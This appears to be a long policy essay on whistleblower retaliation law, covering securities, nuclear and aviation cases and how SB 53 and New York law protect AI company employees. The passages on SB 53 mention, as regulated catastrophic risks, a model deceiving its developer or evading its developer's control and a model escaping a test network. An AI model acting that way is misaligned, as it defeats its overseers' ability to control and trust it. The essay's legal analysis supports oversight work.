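In 2010 Congress added a second way to bring a retaliation claim, in the Dodd-Frank Act. An employee can sue under that law directly in federal court, usually within six years, and can recover twice her lost pay. If the accountant earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for two years, she could recover $800,000 in back pay under Dodd-Frank and $400,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. However, Sarbanes-Oxley also compensates for harms such as emotional distress, which Dodd-Frank's list of remedies omits.

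In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centers, said it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He lost because he had not told the SEC, and he had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

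Somers had a reasonable argument based on another clause of the statute, which forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. Many of those disclosures are internal. The Court replied that the clause still has an effect under its reading. If an employee reports to both the SEC and her manager, and the manager punishes her for the internal report without knowing about her report to the SEC, Dodd-Frank protects her.

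The accountant would therefore be safer writing to the SEC before, or on the same day as, she writes to her manager. If she waits to see how the company responds and it dismisses her at once, Dodd-Frank will not protect her against that dismissal. This rule creates a problem for employers who want to hear about problems first, and it penalizes employees for reporting internally, which is the most common way to report. Employees who report only internally can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but it has a shorter deadline and requires them to file with OSHA first.

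Dodd-Frank also requires the SEC to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential in most circumstances, and she can report anonymously through a lawyer. Anonymity may protect her better than any right to sue, since a company can't punish someone it can't identify. But if managers guess who reported them and invent another reason to fire her, she has to prove that they guessed.

### Awards for tips

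The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, has a similar program. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and awarded about $255 million to 47 people, an average of more than $5 million each. By the end of that year, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since its program began.

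Rodrigues (2022), in *Optimizing Whistleblowing*, calculated that 0.33 percent of tips to the SEC's whistleblower program earned an award, and took this as a sign that the program attracts a very large number of meritless tips. Many surely are meritless, since two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024. But the success rate exaggerates the problem, because a tip that helps the SEC stop a small fraud earns no award and so counts as a failure. If two employees report the same fraud, the second may also get nothing for accurate information because the SEC already had it.

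It is harder to show that awards increase the number of useful reports. The growth in tips is poor evidence, since anyone hoping for money can send one. The study of the False Claims Act by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos is better evidence, because it found that the government joined a larger share of lawsuits after the law's rewards became more attractive. If the rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, we would expect that share to have fallen. The SEC's program requires only a tip, while a whistleblower under the False Claims Act has to file a lawsuit and usually needs a lawyer who believes in it, which probably screens out many weak claims.

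Money is seldom the only motive. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases and of a financial one in 27 percent, although rewards were rarely available. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovered but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. The money may still have mattered, mostly as insurance that made it less frightening to lose a career over something they already thought was right.

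Awards can also help an employee who can't prove why she lost her job, because the SEC pays for information whatever the employer's motive was. But she gets one only if the violation carries penalties and the SEC collects a large enough amount, which may take years. Rodrigues gives the example of an engineer earning $60,000 a year who knows about the software error behind two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and asks whether Congress should offer a bounty for such reports. A percentage of penalties would work only if the error also broke a rule with large fines attached. For dangers that break no rule, a program would need fixed payments or some other way to value the warning.

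### What the record suggests about design

The contributing-factor rule has not by itself produced many victories for employees, who won 13 of the 361 OSHA cases Moberly counted. By a rough estimate from those counts, they would have won about 67, or 19 percent, if OSHA had ruled for them as often as the judges did in the cases where it reached the question of motive. If OSHA had instead ignored the legal obstacles but still ruled for employees on motive 11 percent of the time, they would have won about 36, or 10 percent. With both changes, they would have won about half. These figures are probably too high, because the judges' rate comes from nine cases and the employees who fell outside the law may have had weaker claims. Still, the estimate suggests that broadening the statute or improving the investigations alone would help much less than doing both.

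Letting employees go straight to court is one way to avoid relying on a poor investigator. Rodrigues compared eight years of data and found that retaliation claims brought in court under Dodd-Frank were about 60 percent more likely to succeed than Sarbanes-Oxley claims at OSHA. If 10 percent succeeded at OSHA, for example, 16 percent would succeed in court. This doesn't show that the same employee would do better in court, because lawyers who are paid only if they win choose strong, valuable cases. Rodrigues's interviews with lawyers suggest that this screening explains much of the difference. A highly paid researcher could probably find such a lawyer more easily than a bank teller with equally good evidence, because the researcher's lost pay would be greater.

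Sarbanes-Oxley offers employees a free investigation and the option to sue later. This combination seems sensible, even though the investigations have worked badly, because an employee who can't find a lawyer needs the agency, while one who can may want to go to court as soon as the law allows. Rodrigues and Moberly both suggest giving the investigations to the SEC, which understands securities fraud better than a workplace safety agency does. The same argument would apply to a law on AI safety, since an investigator who can't tell a skipped safety test from a routine schedule change would struggle to judge whether a company had a reason to retaliate.

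The contributing-factor rule may still be useful despite the low win rate. A company that would have to justify a dismissal by clear and convincing evidence at trial has more reason to settle beforehand, so much of the rule's effect may be in cases that never produce a ruling. Publishing settlement amounts without names would help show whether this is so. If employees typically settled for a year's pay or more, the rule would look much more effective than nine merit findings in six years suggest.

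## Outcomes in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear engineers and airline pilots also rarely win retaliation complaints at OSHA. But their regulators understand the hazards they report and can act on them whether or not the employee wins a case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can keep a reactor closed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a plane. Both can also penalize an employer for retaliation.

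### The nuclear rules

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers employees of reactor operators and their contractors, and the NRC's own staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, they may report a suspected violation of nuclear safety law, testify about it, or refuse to take part in it once they have told the employer what is illegal. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, and they can go to court if the department hasn't decided within a year. The law uses the same contributing-factor rule for causation as Sarbanes-Oxley.

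Section 211 also separates the safety hazard from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay acting on a substantial hazard because a related retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department rejects the complaint, the NRC may not count that against the warning. For example, if an engineer reports a faulty valve and loses her retaliation case because the company fired her for something else, the valve may still be faulty and the NRC still has to consider it.

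The NRC enforces the ban on retaliation through its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee protection*, 2011), which lets it fine an operator that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its license. The rule also forbids employment contracts and settlements that discourage people from talking to the NRC. The employee gets none of any fine. The Labor Department provides personal remedies, while the NRC can act only against the employer and, in some cases, the manager responsible, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*.

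The NRC has separate procedures for dissent among its own staff. They can file a differing professional opinion if they disagree with a position the agency has already adopted, or a "nonconcurrence" if they disagree with a draft. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). That could mean that they settle most disagreements informally or that few trust the process.

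In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. The old process was too slow, because an objection that takes six months to resolve may come too late to change anything. But even 21 business days is a short time to examine a difficult technical dispute, and the NRC itself rates the importance of challenges to its own decisions.

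### Millstone

In the 1990s Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. In 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for retaliating against Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported unreliable instruments. By then another engineer, George Galatis, had found that when Unit 1 stopped for refueling, its operators moved all the fuel into a cooling pool at once, although the plant's safety documents assumed that they would normally move about a third. They also began less than the required 250 hours after shutdown, which shortened the outage and saved money.

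Galatis pressed his managers for about two years before going to the NRC. He said his performance rating fell and he suffered subtle harassment. The NRC gave him little help at first. Its inspector general found that NRC staff had known about the refueling practice for years without realizing it broke the rules. In August 1995 Galatis filed a formal petition, and the following March *Time* magazine put him on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

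The NRC then refused to let any of the units restart without a vote of its commissioners. In October 1996 it ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an independent firm to oversee how the company treated employees who raised concerns. The next year managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. The company decided the dismissals were improper and set up a board of executives to review serious discipline before it took effect. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. Northeast Utilities paid a $2.1 million fine in 1997, then a record. In 1999 it paid another $10 million after pleading guilty to federal crimes that included false statements to the NRC about operators' training.

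The shutdown cost the company more than $1 billion, at least 10,000 times as much as the 1993 fine, which probably explains why it changed its treatment of dissenters after 1996 and not after 1993. The cover story presumably helped too, since the NRC had long known about Galatis's complaint before it acted forcefully. None of this saved Galatis's career, and he left the industry.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

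The NRC can act before retaliation is proven. In January 2016 someone complained to the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, about a hostile environment among operators at its Watts Bar nuclear plant. The inspector general passed the information to the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017). The NRC had already begun its own review, and that March it sent TVA a letter about a "chilled work environment", its term for a workplace where people are afraid to raise safety concerns.

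In its 2016 letter *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that operators at the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) Watts Bar plant feared retaliation, although it had identified no serious safety violation. The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, which had to include an assessment by people independent of the operators' department, and asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter. An earlier order about the same kind of problem was still in force. In 2017, after mediation, the NRC issued another order, in which TVA agreed to many corrective actions, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

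TVA soon faced new complaints. In August 2019 OSHA ordered it to reinstate an employee and pay her $123,460 in back wages. The Department of Labor said TVA had fired her after she raised concerns about required safety checks.

The case of another employee, Beth Wetzel, shows that even a specialist regulator can struggle to prove pretext. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), a ruling by a panel of the agency's administrative judges, describes what happened. In March 2018 Wetzel's boss, Erin Henderson, complained that Wetzel and others were trying to intimidate and undermine her. Among other things, Henderson suspected Wetzel of prompting an NRC inspection. While a TVA lawyer investigated, Wetzel wrote to a vice president, Joseph Shea, that Henderson used company procedures as "punitive and retaliatory tools". TVA's lawyers treated Wetzel's messages as part of a pattern of harassment and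 recommended dismissal. A review board of managers from outside the dispute raised no objection, and TVA fired Wetzel in January 2019.

The Labor Department ordered TVA to reinstate Wetzel and pay her more than $200,000, and TVA said it would appeal (Insurance Journal, 2020). That August, the NRC fined TVA $606,942, banned Shea from nuclear work for five years and cited Henderson for deliberate misconduct (NRC, 2020).

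The NRC then withdrew all of its penalties. Its staff argued that the lawyers' inquiry and the review board were "cover" for retaliation, but the judges who considered Shea's ban found no evidence of that, and the commissioners unanimously agreed. In January 2021 the staff dropped both cases against the managers. In November the judges threw out most of the case against TVA. They left the firing for a hearing, but remarked that the staff had so far produced "scant evidence" of retaliation. Five days later the NRC withdrew everything, including the fine, in its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021).

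Two federal agencies came to different conclusions about the same dismissal. One likely reason is that OSHA needs only reasonable cause at its stage, whereas the NRC would have had to prove its case at a full hearing. Since that hearing never took place, the withdrawal doesn't show that TVA's stated reason for the dismissal was honest. The case also shows the harm a regulator can do by acting too early, because the NRC had publicly accused two managers of deliberate misconduct that it could not prove. The fine would not have hurt TVA much, since it equaled about half an hour's revenue for a utility that took in around $10 billion a year.

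The ruling also narrowed what counts as retaliation under section 211. The judges held that neither an internal investigation nor the 83 days of paid leave that TVA imposed on one of Wetzel's colleagues was an adverse action. They reasoned that section 211 covers only changes to the terms of employment, while the law in the *Burlington* case covers more. The Supreme Court may have weakened this reasoning in a later case, *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), which held that an employee suing under similar wording in Title VII need not show that the harm was significant. Still, a law for AI employees that copied section 211's wording might not protect a dissenter whose company searched her messages for three months and then let her return to work.

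### AIR21 and the pilot sent to a psychiatrist

AIR21, the aviation statute, gives employees only 90 days to file a complaint. The law originally named airlines and their contractors. Bombardier, a Canadian aircraft manufacturer, argued that it was therefore not covered and asked a court to stop a Labor Department case against it. The court refused, according to the Department of Labor (2021). In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress extended the law to manufacturers and their suppliers. The FAA receives a copy of each complaint and can investigate the safety problem separately. It can also fine a company for retaliation, though it seems to do so rarely.

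Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, brought the best-documented AIR21 case. In November 2015 she emailed her superiors about what she considered a culture of fear at the airline. In January 2016 she gave two senior executives, Steve Dickson and Jim Graham, a 43-page report on pilot fatigue, training and safety management. A human resources manager interviewed her for about three hours that March and told Delta's lawyers about the conversation. Nine days after the interview, Graham referred her for a mental health evaluation, and Delta stopped her from flying.

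David Altman, a doctor working for Delta, diagnosed the pilot with bipolar disorder. A panel at the Mayo Clinic found no psychiatric disorder, and a neutral doctor chosen by both sides' doctors found her fit to fly. She regained her medical clearance in August 2017, 17 months after Delta grounded her. OSHA dismissed her complaint in 2018.

She appealed, and an administrative law judge, Scott Morris, ruled for her in the Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020). Delta argued that no executive could ignore a doctor's recommendation after the 2015 Germanwings disaster, in which a co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner. Morris agreed that mental health evaluations are valuable but found that Delta had misused this one. Graham had suggested a mental health referral months before the interview that supposedly prompted it. An employee relations manager had also helped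 run what should have been a medical process, and drafted letters for Altman to send to the other doctors.

Morris was also troubled that Delta told the FAA about the diagnosis only after other doctors had contradicted it. This timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Delta's early silence was normal, because its agreement with the pilots' union was meant to keep the FAA out of such evaluations. Delta had also gone to the FAA in a similar way in an earlier case about drugs and alcohol, which suggests that it may simply have resented losing. Graham's early interest in a referral is much better evidence of retaliation.

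Morris awarded Petitt $500,000 for emotional distress and damage to her reputation, plus higher future pay. In March 2022 the Administrative Review Board upheld his finding of retaliation but canceled both awards, partly because Petitt had offered no medical evidence or family testimony of severe distress, according to the Department of Labor. In contrast to the TVA ruling, the board held that an investigation or medical evaluation can be an adverse action if the employer carries it out in bad faith.

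Morris had also ordered Delta to send his decision to its pilots, whose number eTurboNews put at 13,500. In June 2022 he addressed that requirement again in an order from the Department of Labor (2022). That October he approved a settlement, which FLYING reported was believed to be $500,000. Delta dropped its appeal and called that a "business decision", according to AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award*. The case had taken more than six years. In the meantime Dickson had become head of the FAA, and he still held that post when Morris ruled against Delta, Dickson's former employer. A specialist regulator often hires from the industry it oversees, so employees may reasonably wonder whether it is impartial.

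Airlines can also win under AIR21 when they have a good reason to be careful. American Airlines suspended an employee, Reed, with pay soon after he reported a problem with a door. The judge accepted that his report was protected and that the suspension was an adverse action. But the airline had received a serious allegation of sabotage, and the judge found that it would have suspended him out of "extreme caution" even without the report. The Administrative Review Board agreed, as the Seventh Circuit (2023) recounts. An AI company with real evidence of stolen model weights could make a similar argument.

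### Boeing

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, reported that workers left sharp metal slivers near flight-control wiring and that defective parts had gone missing. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of his account, finding that Boeing could not locate at least 53 faulty parts, and told the company to fix the problem. Barnett retired that March. In his AIR21 complaint he said that managers had marked him down for putting problems in writing and had blocked his attempts to transfer. Boeing denied retaliating.

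OSHA took almost four years to dismiss Barnett's retaliation complaint against Boeing. He appealed, and a hearing was due in June 2024. He died in Charleston on March 9 of that year, before he had finished his deposition. The police concluded that he had killed himself. No judge decided whether Boeing had retaliated. His family sued in 2025, blaming the company for his death, and Boeing settled within months for at least $50,000, according to court filings.

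The system handled Barnett's safety claims reasonably well, since the FAA checked them and acted on some within months. His retaliation complaint still had no final decision after seven years, and AIR21 gave him no right to take it to a jury while it was pending.

Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems, reported badly drilled holes in 737 MAX fuselages. Spirit fired him in April 2023, saying he had missed a different defect. He complained to the Labor Department but died of an infection a year after his firing, before the department ruled. The defect he allegedly missed was real, so his case would probably have depended on how Spirit treated other auditors who missed defects. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate committee in April 2024 that the company had threatened him and moved him to another program after he complained about gaps between sections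 of the 787. Boeing said that the plane was safe and that the company forbids retaliation.

Individual cases like these can't show how common fear is, but a survey and an expert review provide some independent evidence. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, published later by congressional investigators, 29 percent of respondents who certified planes on the FAA's behalf worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. After the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to convene an expert panel on the safety culture of companies that do such work. The panel held more than 250 interviews and reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganizing its certification staff, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. It also found that many employees did not understand or trust the company's reporting channels. By then,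 AIR21 had clearly covered Boeing for more than three years.

### Confidential incident reports

Aviation also has a way to learn about hazards without anyone accusing an employer. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misread an approach chart. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975. Few people trusted the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

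Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the industry about hazards, and keep the reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will not fine her or suspend her license, provided the violation was accidental, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't bind her employer, which can still dismiss her.

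### What AI companies lack and what they could copy

Northeast Utilities changed because its regulator could use its licensing power to keep reactors offline until the company treated dissenters better. A US company needs no license to train or release an AI model, so no agency could make the same threat about its models. Judging by the size of the fines at Millstone and TVA, a fine would be a poor substitute.

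Both industries also have detailed safety standards. Galatis could point to a 250-hour rule, and a tired pilot can cite legal limits on working hours. Courts have required that reports under section 211 concern safety "definitively and specifically", and this requirement is much easier to meet when a rule defines what is safe. A researcher who thinks a model's reasoning has become too hard to monitor has no agreed limit to cite, although her company's published safety framework may set its own.

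The table shows which features rely on these things.

| Feature | What it relies on | Possible for AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending operations | Licensing | No |
| Investigating the hazard separately from the job dispute | A body with technical staff and access to the company | Partly, if a state or outside evaluator had that access |
| Chilled work environment letters | A regulator that can interview staff | Partly, through an outside monitor the company agrees to |
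| Ban on agreements that discourage reports | A statute or company policy | Yes |
| Sending a ruling to the whole workforce | A court order or settlement | Yes |
| Differing professional opinions | Company policy | Yes |
| Review of discipline before it takes effect | Company policy | Yes |
| Confidential incident reports | A neutral organization that employees trust | Yes, without immunity from government penalties |

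A company could easily adopt a procedure for differing professional opinions. An engineer who opposed a release could file a written objection, and people outside her chain of command would have to answer it in writing within two or three weeks. If the company dismissed her later, she would have a dated record of what she had said and who knew about it. An honest company could also use the record to show that it had taken her objection seriously.

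A review of proposed discipline is only as good as the information the reviewers get. At TVA, the review board based its decision on an evaluation from Shea, the executive who wanted to dismiss Wetzel. An AI company's review board should also hear from the employee.

The NASA system may be the most useful model for accusations about confidential information. A company could promise not to punish employees for accidental breaches they report within ten days. This would help the company learn about more of its leaks and make it harder to save up a minor mistake to use against a critic later. If Wang's account is accurate and OpenAI had made such a promise, it could not have used the email she opened by accident as a reason to dismiss her.

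## Which laws protect AI employees now

Many of the practices that worry AI safety researchers are legal. No US statute forbids a company from training a model whose reasoning nobody can read, or from testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a network it might escape. Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of violations, so whether an AI researcher is protected when she objects to such a test depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

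### The general laws

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It applies even if finding problems is her job, which matters for safety staff, and it forbids punishing someone because the employer thinks she may report. But it doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, however serious.

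A dismissed employee in California can also sue under the public policy exception to at-will employment if the policy comes from a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said he lost his job for telling managers that the company was shipping defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him sue because the policy came from federal aviation rules. Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this exception already gives AI employees significant rights. That seems optimistic, because AI has few safety rules like those for aircraft parts. An employee would probably have to cite SB 53, and the company would respond that the Legislature chose to protect only some reports of danger.

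New York's general whistleblower law is better for AI employees. Since 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken. They can report the danger to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant danger to one person is enough.

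New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no whistleblower protection of its own, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The omission matters less because section 740 already covers more than California's AI law does, but section 740 doesn't help the many frontier AI employees who work in San Francisco.

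The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes contractors and supervisors. If 20 engineers signed a letter against their company's secrecy agreements, the act would probably protect them, since those agreements are a condition of their jobs. It probably would not protect them if the letter asked the company to delay a model for the public's sake. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, on the grounds that they were worried about the residents rather than themselves.

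Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are among them, so the law reaches US staff at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. A private company such as OpenAI comes under the law only once a share registration takes effect, and filing the paperwork is not enough. (Dodd-Frank can apply to a private company that defrauds its investors, but only if the employee tells the SEC.)

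Sarbanes-Oxley protects a researcher at a listed company only if she connects her warning to fraud or a breach of securities rules. Suppose the company tells investors that it runs a certain safety test on every model, and she finds that it skipped the test on the latest one. The law may well protect her if she reports this as a false statement to investors, but it probably won't if she reports it only as dangerous. More warnings will qualify for protection as AI companies go public, because a prospectus has to describe the company's risks, and any specific claim in it about safety practices can turn out to be false.

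### What SB 53 lets every employee report

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. The other leading companies have very probably passed the threshold by now, but an employee at a smaller company may not know whether the law covers her employer.

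California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) affects employees most through the duties it places on companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties.

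How much this helps depends on the framework, which the company writes itself. A promise to run hacking tests only on isolated networks gives a researcher something definite to report if the company breaks it, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" may not, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

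### Who may report a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 protects only covered employees when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a legal violation. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include certain thefts of model weights and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, which favors the broader reading. Balesni, Korbak and Wang would probably have qualified under either reading. An engineer who keeps the training computers running might not, though she could be the first to notice a model doing something it shouldn't.

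SB 53 also omits section 1102.5's wording about employees whom the company only expects to disclose a danger. It forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" one. If a company learned that a covered employee planned to write to the attorney general and dismissed her before she did, it could argue that she had not yet disclosed anything.

The danger itself has to meet several conditions. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

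- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions leave out some serious dangers. If a person directs a model to attack a power grid, the second item doesn't apply, however many people die. A model that contributes to hundreds of separate deaths over a year may never cause a single incident large enough to count. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin criticizes this exclusion, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but harmed people's health.

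An employee who warns of a billion-dollar loss may still not be protected, because the employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a danger to "public health or safety" resulting from the catastrophic risk. A warning about a model that could empty bank accounts without physically hurting anyone might not qualify.

The law doesn't specify how likely the disaster has to be. A near-certain accident that would kill 40 people falls below the threshold, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000, an average of ten deaths, might count if a court considered that chance "material". A researcher dealing with a new kind of risk can seldom estimate either the probability or the death toll well.

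The law covers foreseeable risks, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in one. She can be wrong about the risk and still have a claim, so some criticism of the threshold goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, published a comparison that lists reports made before harm occurs as unprotected. It quotes Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, who said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. An employee must still decide whether to speak before any court has said what counts as a reasonable belief about such risks.

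### Where the report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this hardly matters because the federal attorney general is a federal authority anyway. The law doesn't settle the more important question of whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

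The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects a covered employee who reports a violation to that office, but she may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law. The list also omits journalists, outside evaluators and the public, with no exception for emergencies.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and must send them monthly updates. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. The quarterly rule makes it hard for a board to claim later that it wasn't told about a danger.

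Anonymity is a less reliable protection because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to look for the person behind an anonymous report. The details of a report may also identify its author if only six people worked on the test it describes. Anyone with a good-faith belief can use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed her.

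### Remedies and penalties

Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue, and the contributing-factor rule applies. A court may order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. Luskin objects that the statute, unlike most whistleblower laws, doesn't specify back pay or damages.

Its rule on temporary orders, which apply while a case is pending, is unusually strong. The court must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company could still dispute whether reinstatement is "appropriate" for someone it accuses of leaking.

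The financial penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not for retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The Institute for Law & AI cites the ordinary penalty in section 1102.5 for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Even this penalty may not apply when a covered employee reported a danger but no legal violation, because section 1102.5 is about violations.

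A company could raise its own penalty for retaliation by promising in its framework not to retaliate. Breaking that promise would arguably violate the framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. Employees and safety groups could reasonably ask for such a promise, and a company that doesn't intend to retaliate would lose little by making it.

### The argument over the narrow group

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees, according to California State Assembly staff. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Legislature cut protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute. A company can therefore use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from going to a regulator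 after the company ignores a warning.

One argument for protecting only this narrow group is that employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are best placed to judge catastrophic risks, so their reports will be better informed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also defended the limit. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly, and that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets.

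SB 53's protections for employees pose little risk to trade secrets. The law protects only reports made to government officials or people inside the company. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report to other agencies.

The argument about expertise is stronger, because most employees can't judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But the reasonable cause requirement already deals with uninformed reports. The narrow definition matters only when an employee has reasonable cause but holds a job the definition doesn't cover, and it is hard to see why a company should be free to punish her for reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future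 policy. Excluding most of the people who might see that evidence works against this purpose.

Some contractors may have more protection than the text suggests, because California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise. The company usually has to prove, among other things, that the work falls outside its normal business. An AI company would struggle to show that for someone who tests its models every day. Some professional services and dealings between genuine businesses are exempt, so protection would vary by contractor.

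### SB 53 in its first year

No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower sections by early December 2026, and no employee appears to have publicly filed a claim under them. The state also doesn't seem to have published guidance on who counts as a covered employee. The attorney general's first annual report on disclosures from covered employees is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain only anonymous totals, and a low total could mean either that few employees saw serious dangers or that few trusted the law.

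In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating other parts of SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. Section 1102.5 would have protected an employee who reported the same thing to the attorney general, even if OpenAI was right, as long as her reading was reasonable.

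It is also unclear whether the state would act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier AI employees in which every respondent doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't say how many people answered, and Koch founded the group that ran the survey, so it is weak evidence of how common that doubt is. But the doubt is reasonable, since the attorney general's office was only beginning to hire an AI expert when Ganz and Koch wrote.

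### Illinois and Connecticut

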